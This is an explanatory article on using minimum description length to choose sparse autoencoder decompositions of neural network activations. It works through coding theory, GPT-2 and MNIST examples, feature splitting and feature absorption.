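# Minimum description length as a criterion for decomposing neural networks into features and mechanisms

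## What does it mean to describe a neural network in bits?

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing between models of the same data. It favours the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to transmit the model and then the data with its help. Statisticians have used it since the late 1970s to decide, for example, how many terms a fitted polynomial should have. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs, have applied it to the problem of dividing a network into parts. The parts don't come labelled, and most of the many ways to divide a network are useless, so a rule that ranked the divisions by bit count would help.

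### Activations, features and superposition

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, turns each piece of text it reads into a list of 768 activations at every layer. This list is a vector, or a point in 768-dimensional space.

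Most of the 768 numbers don't stand for one thing, because single neurons tend to respond to many concepts at once (see the primer in Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). The usual hypothesis is that the meaningful units are directions in the space, which need not line up with the axes. Such a direction is called a feature. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, and an activation vector is the sum of the features present on that input, each multiplied by a strength.

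A network that represents features as directions, rather than giving each its own axis, can represent more features than it has dimensions. In the experiments of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a tiny network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always present, the trained network gave the two most important features an axis each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 90% of inputs, the trained network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

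Suppose the five directions represent French text, computer code, a date, a person's name and a question, in that order around the pentagon, 72 degrees apart. The feature strengths f become activations x = Wf, where the columns of W are the five directions. The network then estimates the strengths as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and b is a constant. An input that is only in French gives x = (1, 0). Multiplying by Wᵀ compares x with each direction, giving 1 for French, 0.31 for its two neighbours (code and question) and −0.81 for the other two. With b = −0.31, only French stays above zero, at 0.69, and slightly longer direction vectors would raise that to 1.

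For a French text that mentions a date, the comparisons are 0.19 for French, 0.19 for the date and 0.62 for code. Subtracting 0.31 from each leaves only code above zero, so the readout shows computer code, which is absent from the text, and misses both French and the date.

These errors are called interference, and storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. This is useful when features are rarely active. If each of the five features is active independently on a tenth of inputs, two or more are active together on only about 8% of inputs, and not all of these overlaps cause harm. Networks can also compute in superposition, at least in the limited cases demonstrated in the same work, so that a layer carries out more functions than it has neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats superposition as a compression scheme that tolerates some error.

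### Sparse autoencoders and L0

If a network packs its features this way, researchers must recover the directions from the activations alone. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on those activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths, f = ReLU(Ex + b), one for each direction in a learned dictionary. The dictionary size D is usually much larger than the number of entries in x. The decoder then reconstructs x by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths, x̂ = Wf + c. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, λ‖f‖₁, where the constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty drives most strengths to exactly zero. A common variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths.

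The penalty is used because a corpus of text covers a very large number of concepts, while any one sentence contains very few. The penalty seems to work at least some of the time. Peng and colleagues report that early SAEs on a small language model found features with clear meanings, such as "Arabic text".

L0, the average number of non-zero features per input, became the usual measure of an SAE's quality more or less by default. Researchers want features that people can understand, but human ratings are slow and expensive. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) points out that they are also not differentiable, so gradient descent can't optimize for them directly. Nor is there a list of a language model's true features to check against. L0 is easy to count, so researchers usually plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the SAE that reconstructs activations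 better at the same L0. They measure reconstruction quality either by squared error or by "loss recovered", which is how much of the language model's predictive ability survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. If the model's prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with the layer zeroed out and 3.35 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 95% of the gap.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, regard comparing SAEs by fidelity and sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could give every activation vector its own direction. It would reconstruct the data perfectly with an L0 of 1, but explain nothing. Among the more than 200 SAEs they tested, the Matryoshka design did slightly worse on this comparison but much better at keeping separate concepts separate. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a similar problem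 in a toy model whose true features were known. The experimenters built an SAE with the correct directions but allowed it fewer active features than the data contained. An SAE trained under the same limit learned wrong directions, yet reconstructed the data better than the correct one. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still plots fidelity against sparsity, at L0 values of 80 and 160.

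Unlike L0, a count in bits depends on how many features there were to choose from, and a little coding theory is needed to see why.

### What a message costs

A sender and a receiver can agree on a code in advance and then exchange only 0s and 1s. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives a code in which a is 0, b is 10, and c is 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split 01011 into a, b, c without commas.

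In a prefix code, no codeword can begin with another codeword, so each short codeword rules out many longer ones. If 0 stands for a, for example, no other codeword can start with 0. The Kraft inequality says that the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords in such a code is at most 1. For the codewords 0, 10 and 11, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1. These terms can be treated as probabilities, and conversely, the ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p. A one-in-two event takes 1 bit, a one-in-four event takes 2 bits, and a one-in-a-thousand event takes about 10. The lengths need not be whole numbers, because a code designed for an entire long message loses at most one bit to rounding.

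The average number of bits per symbol under the ideal code is the entropy, the sum of p × (−log₂ p) over the possible symbols. If the symbol a occurs half the time and b and c a quarter each, the entropy is 1.5 bits, and no code has a lower average. A code built for the wrong probabilities uses more bits. Swapping the codewords of a and b, for example, raises the average to 1.75 bits.

Much of the bit-counting for neural networks measures how many bits a sender needs to specify which few items in a large set are active. Naming one item out of D takes log₂ D bits, so naming k of them takes about k log₂ D. With D = 1,024 and k = 3, that is 30 bits. This is slightly more than necessary, because the order of the names carries no information, and an ideal code for unordered triples needs 27.4 bits. The sender could instead mark each of the 1,024 items "on" or "off." Each "off" is so probable that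 it takes almost no bits, and the entropy of the whole sequence is 29.6 bits. The methods nearly agree because both exploit the fact that few items are active. Doubling D adds one bit for each active item, but it doesn't change L0, which only counts the active items.

### The MDL principle and the two-part code

Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in his 1978 paper *Modeling by the Shortest Data Description*. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019), that paper also introduced the two-part code, the oldest and simplest way to apply the principle. Grünwald's 2007 book is the standard textbook, and *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020), a data mining survey, also refers readers to it.

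In a two-part code the sender first transmits a model and then the data, encoded with the model's help. The best model is the one that minimises

L(model) + L(data | model),

where L is a length in bits. The second term is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to the data, so a model that fits well makes it small. The first term stops the model from growing without limit.

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a string of 10,000 binary symbols, exactly 2,000 of which are 1s. (Grünwald uses a similar string.) Sending it directly takes 10,000 bits, which amounts to modelling it as tosses of a fair coin. The sender can instead start by announcing the number of 1s. This number is between 0 and 10,000, so announcing it takes log₂ 10,001, or 13.3 bits. Both parties can then use the code for a coin that shows 1 a fifth of the time, which uses 2.32 bits for each 1 and 0.32 bits for each 0, so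 the data take 7,219 bits. Adding 13.3 bits to describe the model therefore shortens the total message by more than 2,700 bits.

A still longer model might let the chance of a 1 depend on the previous symbol, which takes two numbers. If the symbols are independent, the extra number shortens the encoded data by about 0.7 bits on average, purely by fitting noise.

| Model of the string | Model (bits) | Data given the model (bits) | Total (bits) |
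|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Biased coin | 13.3 | 7,219.3 | 7,232.6 |
| Biased coin that depends on the previous symbol | 26.6 | about 7,218.6 | about 7,245 |

Which description is shortest depends on how much data there is and what regularity it contains. For a string of ten symbols with two 1s, announcing the count takes 3.5 bits and the data 7.2, for a total of 10.7, whereas sending the symbols raw takes only 10. For a string that consists of 0001 repeated 2,500 times, coding with the biased coin still takes about 8,126 bits in all. A one-line computer program that prints 0001 in a loop takes 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits a character, and leaves nothing more to send. The program is some 25 times as long as the announced count, but it reduces the total by a factor of more than 20, provided that both parties already share the programming language.

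The length of a model depends on the code used to describe it. Grünwald acknowledges that this is the weak point of the two-part version. There is little choice in how to encode the data, but a model may be short under one code and long under another. The sender and receiver must agree on the code beforehand, because a sender who chose it after seeing the data could let the single symbol 1 stand for the entire string. Later theory replaced the two-part code with one-part codes, which remove much of the arbitrariness for well-behaved families of models. The general solution is to measure everything by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it, but it has been proved that no program can always find the shortest one.

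Grünwald presents MDL's preference for short descriptions as a strategy for learning from limited data, which he says can be clever or stupid but not true or false. MDL also doesn't assume that the world is simple or that one of the candidate models is true.

### Why a lossy description needs a tolerance

Textbook MDL is lossless. The second part of the message corrects any errors the model makes, so the receiver always recovers the exact data. Activations don't fit this scheme well because they are in principle real numbers, which take infinitely many bits to write out in full, and because an SAE's reconstruction leaves an error that nobody intends to transmit.

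If errors go uncorrected, though, the shortest description is an empty message, so one has to fix in advance how much error a description may leave. This limit is called the reconstruction tolerance, ε. Sending a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 means choosing among ten intervals, which takes 3.3 bits, while sending it to within 0.005 means choosing among a hundred, which takes 6.6. The number of bits is therefore undefined until the precision is stated. Ayonrinde and colleagues define the minimum description length of a set of activations as the smallest length that any SAE achieves with its loss below ε. The loss may be the reconstruction error, or the damage to the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The two losses can rank SAEs differently, because a small error in the activations may affect something the rest of the network relies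 on.

### Describing activations or describing computation

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the decoder as the model, which the sender transmits once, and the feature strengths as the data, which the sender transmits for every input. This scheme describes a layer's activations. One can instead try to describe the network's computation, in which parameters turn one set of activations into the next.

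When a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a description of its activations lists the features present at some layer, perhaps one for France and one for capital cities. A description of its computation lists the pieces of the parameters that the model needed to get from the prompt to "Paris", and omits the pieces that handle multiplication or rhyme. A mechanism is a piece that does one such job and can be removed without affecting inputs that don't need it. Methods that describe computation split the network's parameters into components that sum to the original parameters, aiming for each component to implement one mechanism. They measure the description length for an input by counting bits for the components it uses.

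*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sparsifies computations as well as activations. It trains SAEs with an added penalty so that each feature coming out of a sublayer depends on few of the features going in. The method still works with directions in activation space, however, and does not decompose the parameters.

A description of the activations must let the receiver rebuild the activation vector to within ε. A description of the computation on a given input must let the receiver run the network on that input, with the components the description doesn't name removed, and come within ε of the full network's output.

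## How many bits does a sparse autoencoder need to describe an activation?

Ayonrinde and colleagues made the founding proposal in October 2024, in a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. They recast the SAE as a way of sending messages. A sender has an activation vector x and wants a friend to end up with roughly the same vector. The sender runs the encoder on x and transmits the resulting feature strengths f. The friend feeds f to the decoder and gets x̂. The friend can't do this without the decoder, so the sender has to transmit that as well (though not the encoder, which the friend never uses). The description length is then

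DL = |f| + |decoder|,

with both terms in bits. An SAE that reaches the smallest description length possible within the tolerance ε is, in their terms, ε-MDL-optimal.

The name includes the tolerance ε because which SAE gives the shortest description may depend on it. Ayonrinde and colleagues posted the work on the forum LessWrong, where a reader asked whether one SAE could give the shorter description at a loose tolerance and another at a tight one. One of the authors replied that this probably does happen when every strength gets the same number of bits, but that they hadn't tested it rigorously.

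### The cost of the decoder

The sender transmits the decoder once but the strengths for every activation, so the decoder adds fewer bits per token as the data grows. For GPT-2 small, an SAE with 25,000 directions has a decoder of 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. A language model produces one activation vector at each layer for every token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The decoder therefore adds 154 bits per token over a million tokens, but only 0.15 bits per token over a billion. Ayonrinde and colleagues assume enough data for this contribution to vanish, so they count only the strengths.

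An older line of work included the dictionary in the total bit count. In *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) cut photographs into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and rebuilt each patch as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. An SAE's decoder does the same, but they found each pattern's strength with a search procedure instead of an encoder network. Engineers had been setting the dictionary size and the sparsity by hand, and Ramírez and Sapiro wanted to choose both by minimizing the bit count. Their total covers the strengths, the dictionary and all of the leftover error, so the receiver can recover every pixel exactly. With 250 patterns learned from other photographs, their test images took 4.1 bits per pixel on average, compared with 8 uncompressed.

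Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary gives a natural point at which to stop changing its size. One of their algorithms starts with an empty dictionary and adds patterns until the total stops falling. Another starts with a large dictionary and prunes it. On a standard test photograph of boats, three variants of the search stopped at 170, 34 and 20 patterns, with totals of 5.13, 5.19 and 5.22 bits per pixel. The largest dictionary was more than eight times the size of the smallest, but the totals differed by less than 2%. So the minimum can be very shallow, and its exact position is then weak evidence of how many parts the data have.

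Ramírez and Sapiro also specify the dictionary more precisely as the data grow, using roughly half of log₂ n bits per number for n samples. That is 10 bits per number for a million samples and 15 for a billion. The decoder's description therefore gets longer with more data, but its bits per sample still shrink towards zero. The argument does require the dictionary to keep the same number of entries as the data grow. If every new text adds entries, the dictionary's bits per sample don't shrink towards zero.

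### Short codes that nobody can read

If the description length excludes the decoder, there is a much shorter code than any SAE's. The sender transmits GPT-2 itself once, as the decoder, and then sends only the text. The receiver runs the text through the network and recovers every activation exactly, but learns nothing about what the activations mean. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this code takes log₂ 50,257 = 15.6 bits per token, whereas an ordinary SAE takes more than a thousand.

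Ayonrinde and colleagues accept the general point that compression alone doesn't guarantee interpretability, and that a powerful nonlinear decoder could probably achieve shorter codes than an SAE. Their answer is to restrict which codes are eligible. They require "independent additivity": an explanation e of a set of feature strengths must satisfy

e(f₁ + f₂ + …) ≈ e(f₁) + e(f₂) + …,

where each fᵢ is the contribution of one feature. Explaining the features one at a time and adding up the results must come to about the same thing as explaining them all together. The meaning of "adding up" depends on the kind of explanation. For activation vectors it is ordinary vector addition. For descriptions in words it is closer to stringing adjectives together, so that "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to a big blue bouncy ball.

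The argument for requiring that a feature's meaning not depend on which other features are active is based on the limits of human working memory. A dictionary of 25,000 features contains about 312 million pairs, and far more sets of three or more. If meanings depended on these combinations, a person would have to keep track of them, and nobody can. Researchers already read features one at a time, by looking at the inputs on which a single feature is strongest and ignoring the other features. The condition also matters for experiments, because someone who strengthens one feature to steer a model's behaviour can predict the effect only if it doesn't depend on all the other features.

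An ordinary SAE meets the condition because x̂ = Wf + c is a sum with one term per active feature. GPT-2 used as a decoder fails it because what the word "bank" contributes to a layer depends on the words before it. Some decoders with more structure also meet the condition, including those that allow shorter codes by arranging features in trees, where a feature can be active only when its parent is.

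Independent additivity excludes decoders that tangle features together, but it does not ensure that a person can make sense of any one feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues motivate the condition by giving a network's raw activations as an example of entangled, uninterpretable numbers, yet they later use the same activations as a baseline code that satisfies it. Both descriptions are defensible. The 768 coordinates add up to the vector, but the value of a single coordinate has no stable meaning.

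If each feature must be described separately, the length of the whole message is the sum of the lengths for the individual features, DL(f) = Σ DL(fᵢ). The best joint code for all the features would never need more bits on average than this sum, and could need fewer because some features tend to occur together.

### Counting the bits

The simplest code for a list of strengths skips the zeros. For each non-zero strength, the sender names the feature, which takes log₂ D bits, and gives its value, which takes B bits. With L0 non-zero strengths on an average input, the average length is

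DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D).

For layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Ayonrinde and colleagues use a public SAE with D = 25,000 and L0 = 65. They set B = 7, which is 8-bit precision without the sign bit, because feature strengths are never negative. Naming a feature takes 14.6 bits, so each active feature takes 21.6 bits and the whole description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the raw activations at the same precision takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits, though these can be negative, and including a sign bit raises the total to 6,144. An SAE of this width would reach 5,376 bits at about 249 active features per token.

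An SAE can compress an activation even though it replaces 768 numbers with 25,000, because nearly all of the 25,000 are zero and the simple code uses no bits for zeros.

Under this formula, each doubling of the dictionary size D adds one bit per active feature, so a dictionary of 50,000 features shortens the description only if it lowers L0 from 65 to about 62 at the same loss. If L0 falls only to 64, the wider SAE is sparser but its description is longer. In *Evaluating Explanations*, which applies ideas from the philosophy of science to interpretability, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe the change from measuring L0 to measuring description length as a move from parsimony to conciseness. Parsimony is the number of entities an explanation posits, regardless of their complexity, while conciseness is the amount of information in the explanation.

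The formula is an upper bound because the simple code wastes bits in several ways, one of which is recording the order in which the active features are named. Ramírez and Sapiro used a better code, which specifies how many features are active and then which set of that size they form. This takes log₂ D bits plus log₂ of the number of possible sets of that size. For 65 features out of 25,000, it uses 662 bits, compared with 950 for naming them one by one. With 7 bits for each strength, the total drops from 1,405 to about 1,117.

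Ayonrinde and colleagues' own finer count uses entropy, one feature at a time. They round each feature's strengths into bins and record how often each bin occurs, including the bin for zero. Writing p for the frequency of bin α of feature i, the length is

H = Σᵢ Σ_α −p log₂ p.

A feature that is off on 90% of tokens, weak on 5% and strong on 5% takes 0.57 bits per token on average. A feature that is only on or off takes at most one bit, and far less if it is rarely on. If all 25,000 features in the GPT-2 example were equally common, each would be active on 0.26% of tokens. Marking which ones are on would then take 652 bits, and their strengths could add at most 455 more, for a total of at most 1,107 bits, which nearly matches the enumeration code.

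Real features aren't equally common, and this lowers the entropy count. Suppose that 100 of the features were active on 30% of tokens each and the other 24,900 shared the remaining activity equally. L0 would still be 65, but marking the active features would take 470 bits instead of 652. Two SAEs with the same L0 and D can therefore have quite different description lengths, which the simple bound doesn't reflect.

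### The one-hot comparison and its correction

The sparsest dictionary has one entry for every activation vector, which is called a one-hot code. Ayonrinde and colleagues based its size on the number of possible texts. The SAE was trained on passages of 128 tokens, so there are 50,257^128 possible passages, and identifying one takes 128 × log₂(50,257) ≈ 1,999 bits. The published figure, however, is 13,993 bits per token.

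A reader of the LessWrong post tried to reproduce the figure for the one-hot code and got 1,999 bits. An author replied that they had also multiplied by 7, the number of bits in a strength, but said one could argue for leaving the strength out and using 1,999, which would still exceed the SAE's 1,405. However, the bound adds the strength's bits, B, to log₂ D and multiplies the sum by L0, which is 1 here. The one-hot code therefore takes 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, and the published figure is about seven times too large.

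| Description of one GPT-2 activation vector | L0 | D | Published bits | Bits from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE for layer 8 | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One-hot code | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The comparison with raw activations is unchanged, and the SAE still has the shortest description of the three. But its advantage over the one-hot code shrinks from a factor of ten to 1.4, and the one-hot code is now comfortably shorter than the raw activations. A gap this small means other simplifications could matter. One, acknowledged in the paper, is that the SAE's description is lossy, explaining 93% of the variance, while the other two are exact.

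The calculation also treats every feature, and every passage, as equally likely. The author who replied to the reader pointed out that an SAE should need fewer than 1,405 bits in practice, because some features are much more common than others. The one-hot code would improve too, since its 2,006 bits allow 15.6 bits for each token, which assumes that all strings of tokens are equally likely. Real text is much more predictable, and a code that averaged under 11 bits per token would bring the one-hot description below 1,405 bits. The calculation doesn't show which description would be shorter if both used good codes.

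Leaving the decoder out of the count creates a more basic problem, because it makes a lookup table of activations seem better than the SAE. Ayonrinde and colleagues describe the one-hot dictionary as having an entry for each activation in the dataset, but the size they give it is the number of possible passages, which is far larger than any dataset. A dataset of a billion tokens has at most a billion activation vectors, and identifying one of them takes 30 bits. With 7 more bits for the strength, the table describes the dataset in 37 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE. The table is a bad description because each decoder entry takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits and serves a single token, so the decoder's share per token doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

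The other defence is to measure the loss on new text, where the table would have no matching entry and its loss would exceed any reasonable tolerance. According to a footnote in the LessWrong post, the criterion can't always rule out such extreme solutions, because the outcome depends on the tolerance and the dataset. So the GPT-2 figures show that a working SAE compresses activations by a factor of nearly four, with some error, but they are much weaker evidence that the bit count rejects codes that are too sparse.

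### Choosing an SAE by description length

For comparing SAEs on real data, Ayonrinde and colleagues give a five-step procedure:

1. Fix the tolerance ε, on either the reconstruction error or the language model's prediction loss. For small datasets, measure the reconstruction error on held-out data.
2. Train a set of SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, all within the tolerance.
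3. Find the precision the strengths need, by rounding them more and more coarsely until the added error breaks the tolerance.
4. Compute the entropy of each feature's rounded strengths and add up the results.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

The precision chosen in the third step affects the total as much as the dictionary size does. In the GPT-2 example, one extra bit of precision adds 65 bits per token, the same as doubling the dictionary. Without a rule for the precision, anyone could shorten a description by rounding more coarsely. Another LessWrong reader suggested giving each feature its own precision, since a network may use some features only as on or off and others as finely graded values. An author replied that the entropy already distinguishes these cases, because an on-off feature fills only two bins, but confirmed that they had used one precision for all features.

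The procedure selects among finished SAEs and doesn't train them to have short descriptions. It therefore takes a lot of compute, since each candidate needs a full training run, and the selected SAE can only be as good as the best candidate. The authors list this as a limitation and suggest adding the entropy to the training loss.

### The MNIST experiment

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the procedure on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained the SAEs on the images themselves, not on a network's activations, so each learned feature can be viewed as a picture. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active features over a batch of images, so a complicated image can use more features than a simple one. They typically trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data. The tolerance was a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images.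 Rounding the strengths to about 5 bits each changed the error by about 0.0001, roughly as much as it varied between SAEs.

All the SAEs in the comparison therefore reconstructed the digits about equally well, but they differed in how many features they had and how many they used per image. In the dense SAEs, which had narrow dictionaries and many active features, description length rose linearly with L0 because most of the bits encoded the feature strengths. Their features were small fragments that could belong to almost any digit. In the densest SAEs, the features began to resemble the diffuse patterns of principal component analysis, which describes data with a few dense directions.

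At the sparse end, L0 was small, but the dictionaries were so wide that identifying the active features took many bits, and the total description length rose again. The features there looked like whole digits and were close to copies of particular images in the dataset. Description length was lowest between the two extremes, where the features were longer line segments, or pen strokes, that could appear in several different digits. Choosing an SAE by L0 alone would have selected one with memorised digits.

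The result is encouraging, since people do write digits in strokes, but the experiment was small and used a favourable dataset. The authors judged the features by eye, from a sample that ran from the most frequently active to the rarest, with no human ratings or downstream test. The memorised digits looked noisy partly because the authors had to stop training the sparse SAEs early to prevent overfitting, so those SAEs weren't trained to the same standard as the others. The description length also began to rise at about the dictionary size where some features stopped being active on any input. The authors suspected a link but didn't test it systematically.

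Ayonrinde and Jaburi later listed a principled choice of dictionary size among the problems that description length had solved for SAEs, although they still consider the right measure of simplicity an open question for interpretability. The MNIST curve is incomplete evidence for that choice of size because it, too, leaves out the decoder. It counts only the strengths, on the assumption that data are plentiful, but MNIST has just 60,000 training images. At 5 bits per number, a feature of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels takes 3,920 bits to transmit, so 1,000 features add about 65 bits to the description of each training image, while naming 20 active features out of 1,000 and giving their strengths takes about 300 bits. The wide SAEs also overfit, which usually means there are too few data for the size of the model. Counting the decoder would penalise the memorised digits even more heavily and move the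 minimum towards smaller dictionaries, by an amount that was not measured.

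## When do the fewest bits and the fewest active features disagree?

On MNIST the description got longer again at the sparse end, but the SAEs there differed in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate where minimising bits and minimising L0 lead to different choices. Ayonrinde and colleagues also solve two small cases by hand, each with two binary features. They trained no SAE on either case, so these results show what the formulas imply but not what training would produce.

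### Splitting two features that overlap

When a wider SAE is trained on the same activations, some features of the narrower SAE break up into more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for full stops, commas and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general. A related distortion is a single feature for red triangles. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept splitting that introduces a real distinction, but object to cases like the dozens of features that one SAE learned for the letter P in different contexts, which use up the dictionary and explain little.

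Let A be "red" and B be "triangle", each either present or absent, with directions v_A and v_B. The activation vector is then 0, v_A, v_B or v_A + v_B. An unsplit dictionary has two entries, v_A and v_B, and reconstructs a red triangle by adding them. A split dictionary has three entries, one for "red but not a triangle", one for "a triangle but not red" and one for "red triangle", whose direction is v_A + v_B. At most one of the three is active at a time. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so only the counts of bits and active features can distinguish them.

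Write p_A and p_B for how often each feature is present and p_AB for how often both are. Then

L0 (unsplit) = p_A + p_B,
L0 (split) = p_A + p_B − p_AB,

because a red triangle activates one entry instead of two. Splitting lowers L0 whenever the two features ever coincide. The bits, counted one feature at a time, are

DL (unsplit) = H(p_A) + H(p_B),
DL (split) = H(p_A − p_AB) + H(p_B − p_AB) + H(p_AB),

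where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

Suppose each feature is present on 10% of inputs. The unsplit dictionary takes 2 × 0.469 = 0.938 bits per input, however often the features coincide. If they are independent, they coincide on 1% of inputs, and the split dictionary takes 2 × 0.436 + 0.081 = 0.954 bits, so it is sparser but has a longer description. If they coincide on 8% of inputs, the split dictionary takes 2 × 0.141 + 0.402 = 0.685 bits, so it is sparser and has a shorter description.

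| Both present on | Correlation | L0 unsplit | L0 split | Bits unsplit | Bits split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| 8% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The correlation is (p_AB − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where each feature has probability p. Ayonrinde and colleagues draw the resulting boundary for features of equal probability. The split dictionary has the shorter description only when the correlation is above this boundary. When p is 10%, the boundary is a correlation of about 0.16.

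Minimising bits favours the dictionary whose features are closer to independent. No code can average fewer bits than the joint entropy of A and B, and this minimum is the same for both dictionaries because splitting only relabels the four possible inputs. Independent additivity requires a separate code for each feature, which uses extra bits when the features are dependent. If A and B are independent, the unsplit dictionary reaches the minimum of 0.938 bits. The split dictionary uses 0.016 bits more, because its features are always slightly dependent, since the presence of one rules out the other two. If A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, the minimum falls to 0.680 bits. The split dictionary then uses 0.006 bits more than the minimum, and the unsplit one uses 0.258 more.

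This would prevent less undesirable splitting than the 10% example suggests, because SAE features are usually much rarer. For two features that are each present on 1% of inputs, the split dictionary has the shorter description once their correlation exceeds about 0.017. In general, for rare features, this happens when the pair coincides more than e (about 2.7) times as often as it would by chance. Many related concepts in ordinary text must coincide that often. An average feature in the GPT-2 dictionary is active on 0.26% of tokens, and at that frequency a correlation below 0.005 is enough to favor splitting.

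Leaving out the decoder further understates the bits needed for splitting. Suppose two such features occur together ten times as often as they would by chance. Splitting them saves about 0.00013 bits per token but adds one direction, or 6,144 bits, to the dictionary. The total saving exceeds those added bits only after nearly 50 million tokens. On a smaller dataset, the description length including the decoder is shorter if the pair stays unsplit.

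### Sending a child feature only when its parent is active

In the other worked case, one feature implies the other. All birds are animals, so "animal" (A) is present whenever "bird" (B) is. A conventional SAE can represent the pair as "bird" and "generic animal", meaning an animal that isn't a bird. These never occur together, so L0 is p_A, and the description takes H(p_A − p_B) + H(p_B) bits.

The alternative is to send "animal" first and then "bird" only if there is an animal:

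DL = H(p_A) + p_A × H(p_B|A),

where p_B|A = p_B / p_A is the fraction of animals that are birds. If there is no animal, the receiver already knows that there is no bird, and the second part of the message is empty.

The average length of this code is the entropy of A plus the average entropy that remains in B once A is known. That sum is the joint entropy of A and B, so no code for the pair can be shorter on average. Separate codes for "bird" and "generic animal" describe the same three situations, so they can match this length only if the two features are independent. Features that exclude each other are independent only if one of them never occurs, so the hierarchical code is shorter whenever both occur.

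The hierarchy isn't sparser, though. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its L0 as p_A + p_B|A, which can't be right. If animals appear on 1% of inputs and 90% of them are birds, that expression equals 0.91, but L0 can't exceed 0.02, because at most two features are active on that 1% of inputs. "Bird" is active with probability p_A × p_B|A = p_B, so the expected number of active features is p_A + p_B, or 0.019 here. Their point still holds, because p_A + p_B is greater than p_A, so minimising L0 would never select the hierarchy.

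For animals on 10% of inputs and birds on 2%, the possible descriptions compare as follows.

| Features and code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and bird, separate codes | 0.12 | 0.610 |
| Generic animal and bird, separate codes | 0.10 | 0.544 |
| Animal, then bird only if there is an animal | 0.12 | 0.541 |

The hierarchical code is 11% shorter than separate codes for the same two features. It is only 0.0024 bits shorter, or less than half a percent, than separate codes for "generic animal" and "bird". This second saving is larger when the features are common. If animals appear in half of all inputs and birds in a quarter, the hierarchical code takes 1.5 bits, while separate codes for "generic animal" and "bird" take 1.62.

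### Absorption and the features with holes in them

Someone who looked at the inputs that activate the "generic animal" feature would see dogs, fish and horses, label it "animal", and not notice that it never fires for birds. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this in real SAEs and named it feature absorption. In a public SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B language model, one feature fires on words that start with S and classifies them fairly well (an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81). It doesn't fire on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its direction contains a small component of "starts with S". That component is about a fifth as large as in the main feature, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, which makes up the difference. Switching off the "short" feature damaged the model's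 ability to name the word's first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect when the experimenters first removed the "starts with S" component from it, so the damage came from losing that component.

They trace absorption to the sparsity penalty, with a short proof. Let f₁ be the parent direction and f₂ the child, at right angles and each of length 1. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The parent's encoder reads f₁ − δf₂, and the child's decoder writes f₂ + δf₁. When both features are present, the parent fires at strength 1 − δ and the child at 1, and the reconstruction is

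(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂,

which is exact for any δ. The penalty on the sum of strengths is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, where p₁₁ is the probability of parent and child together and p₁₀ that of the parent alone. It falls steadily from 2p₁₁ + p₁₀ to p₁₁ + p₁₀ as δ goes from 0 to 1, so gradient descent has a smooth slope leading to full absorption and no reconstruction error to hold it back. In a toy model with four known features, an SAE recovered all four when they fired independently, and absorbed the parent as soon as one feature could fire only alongside another.

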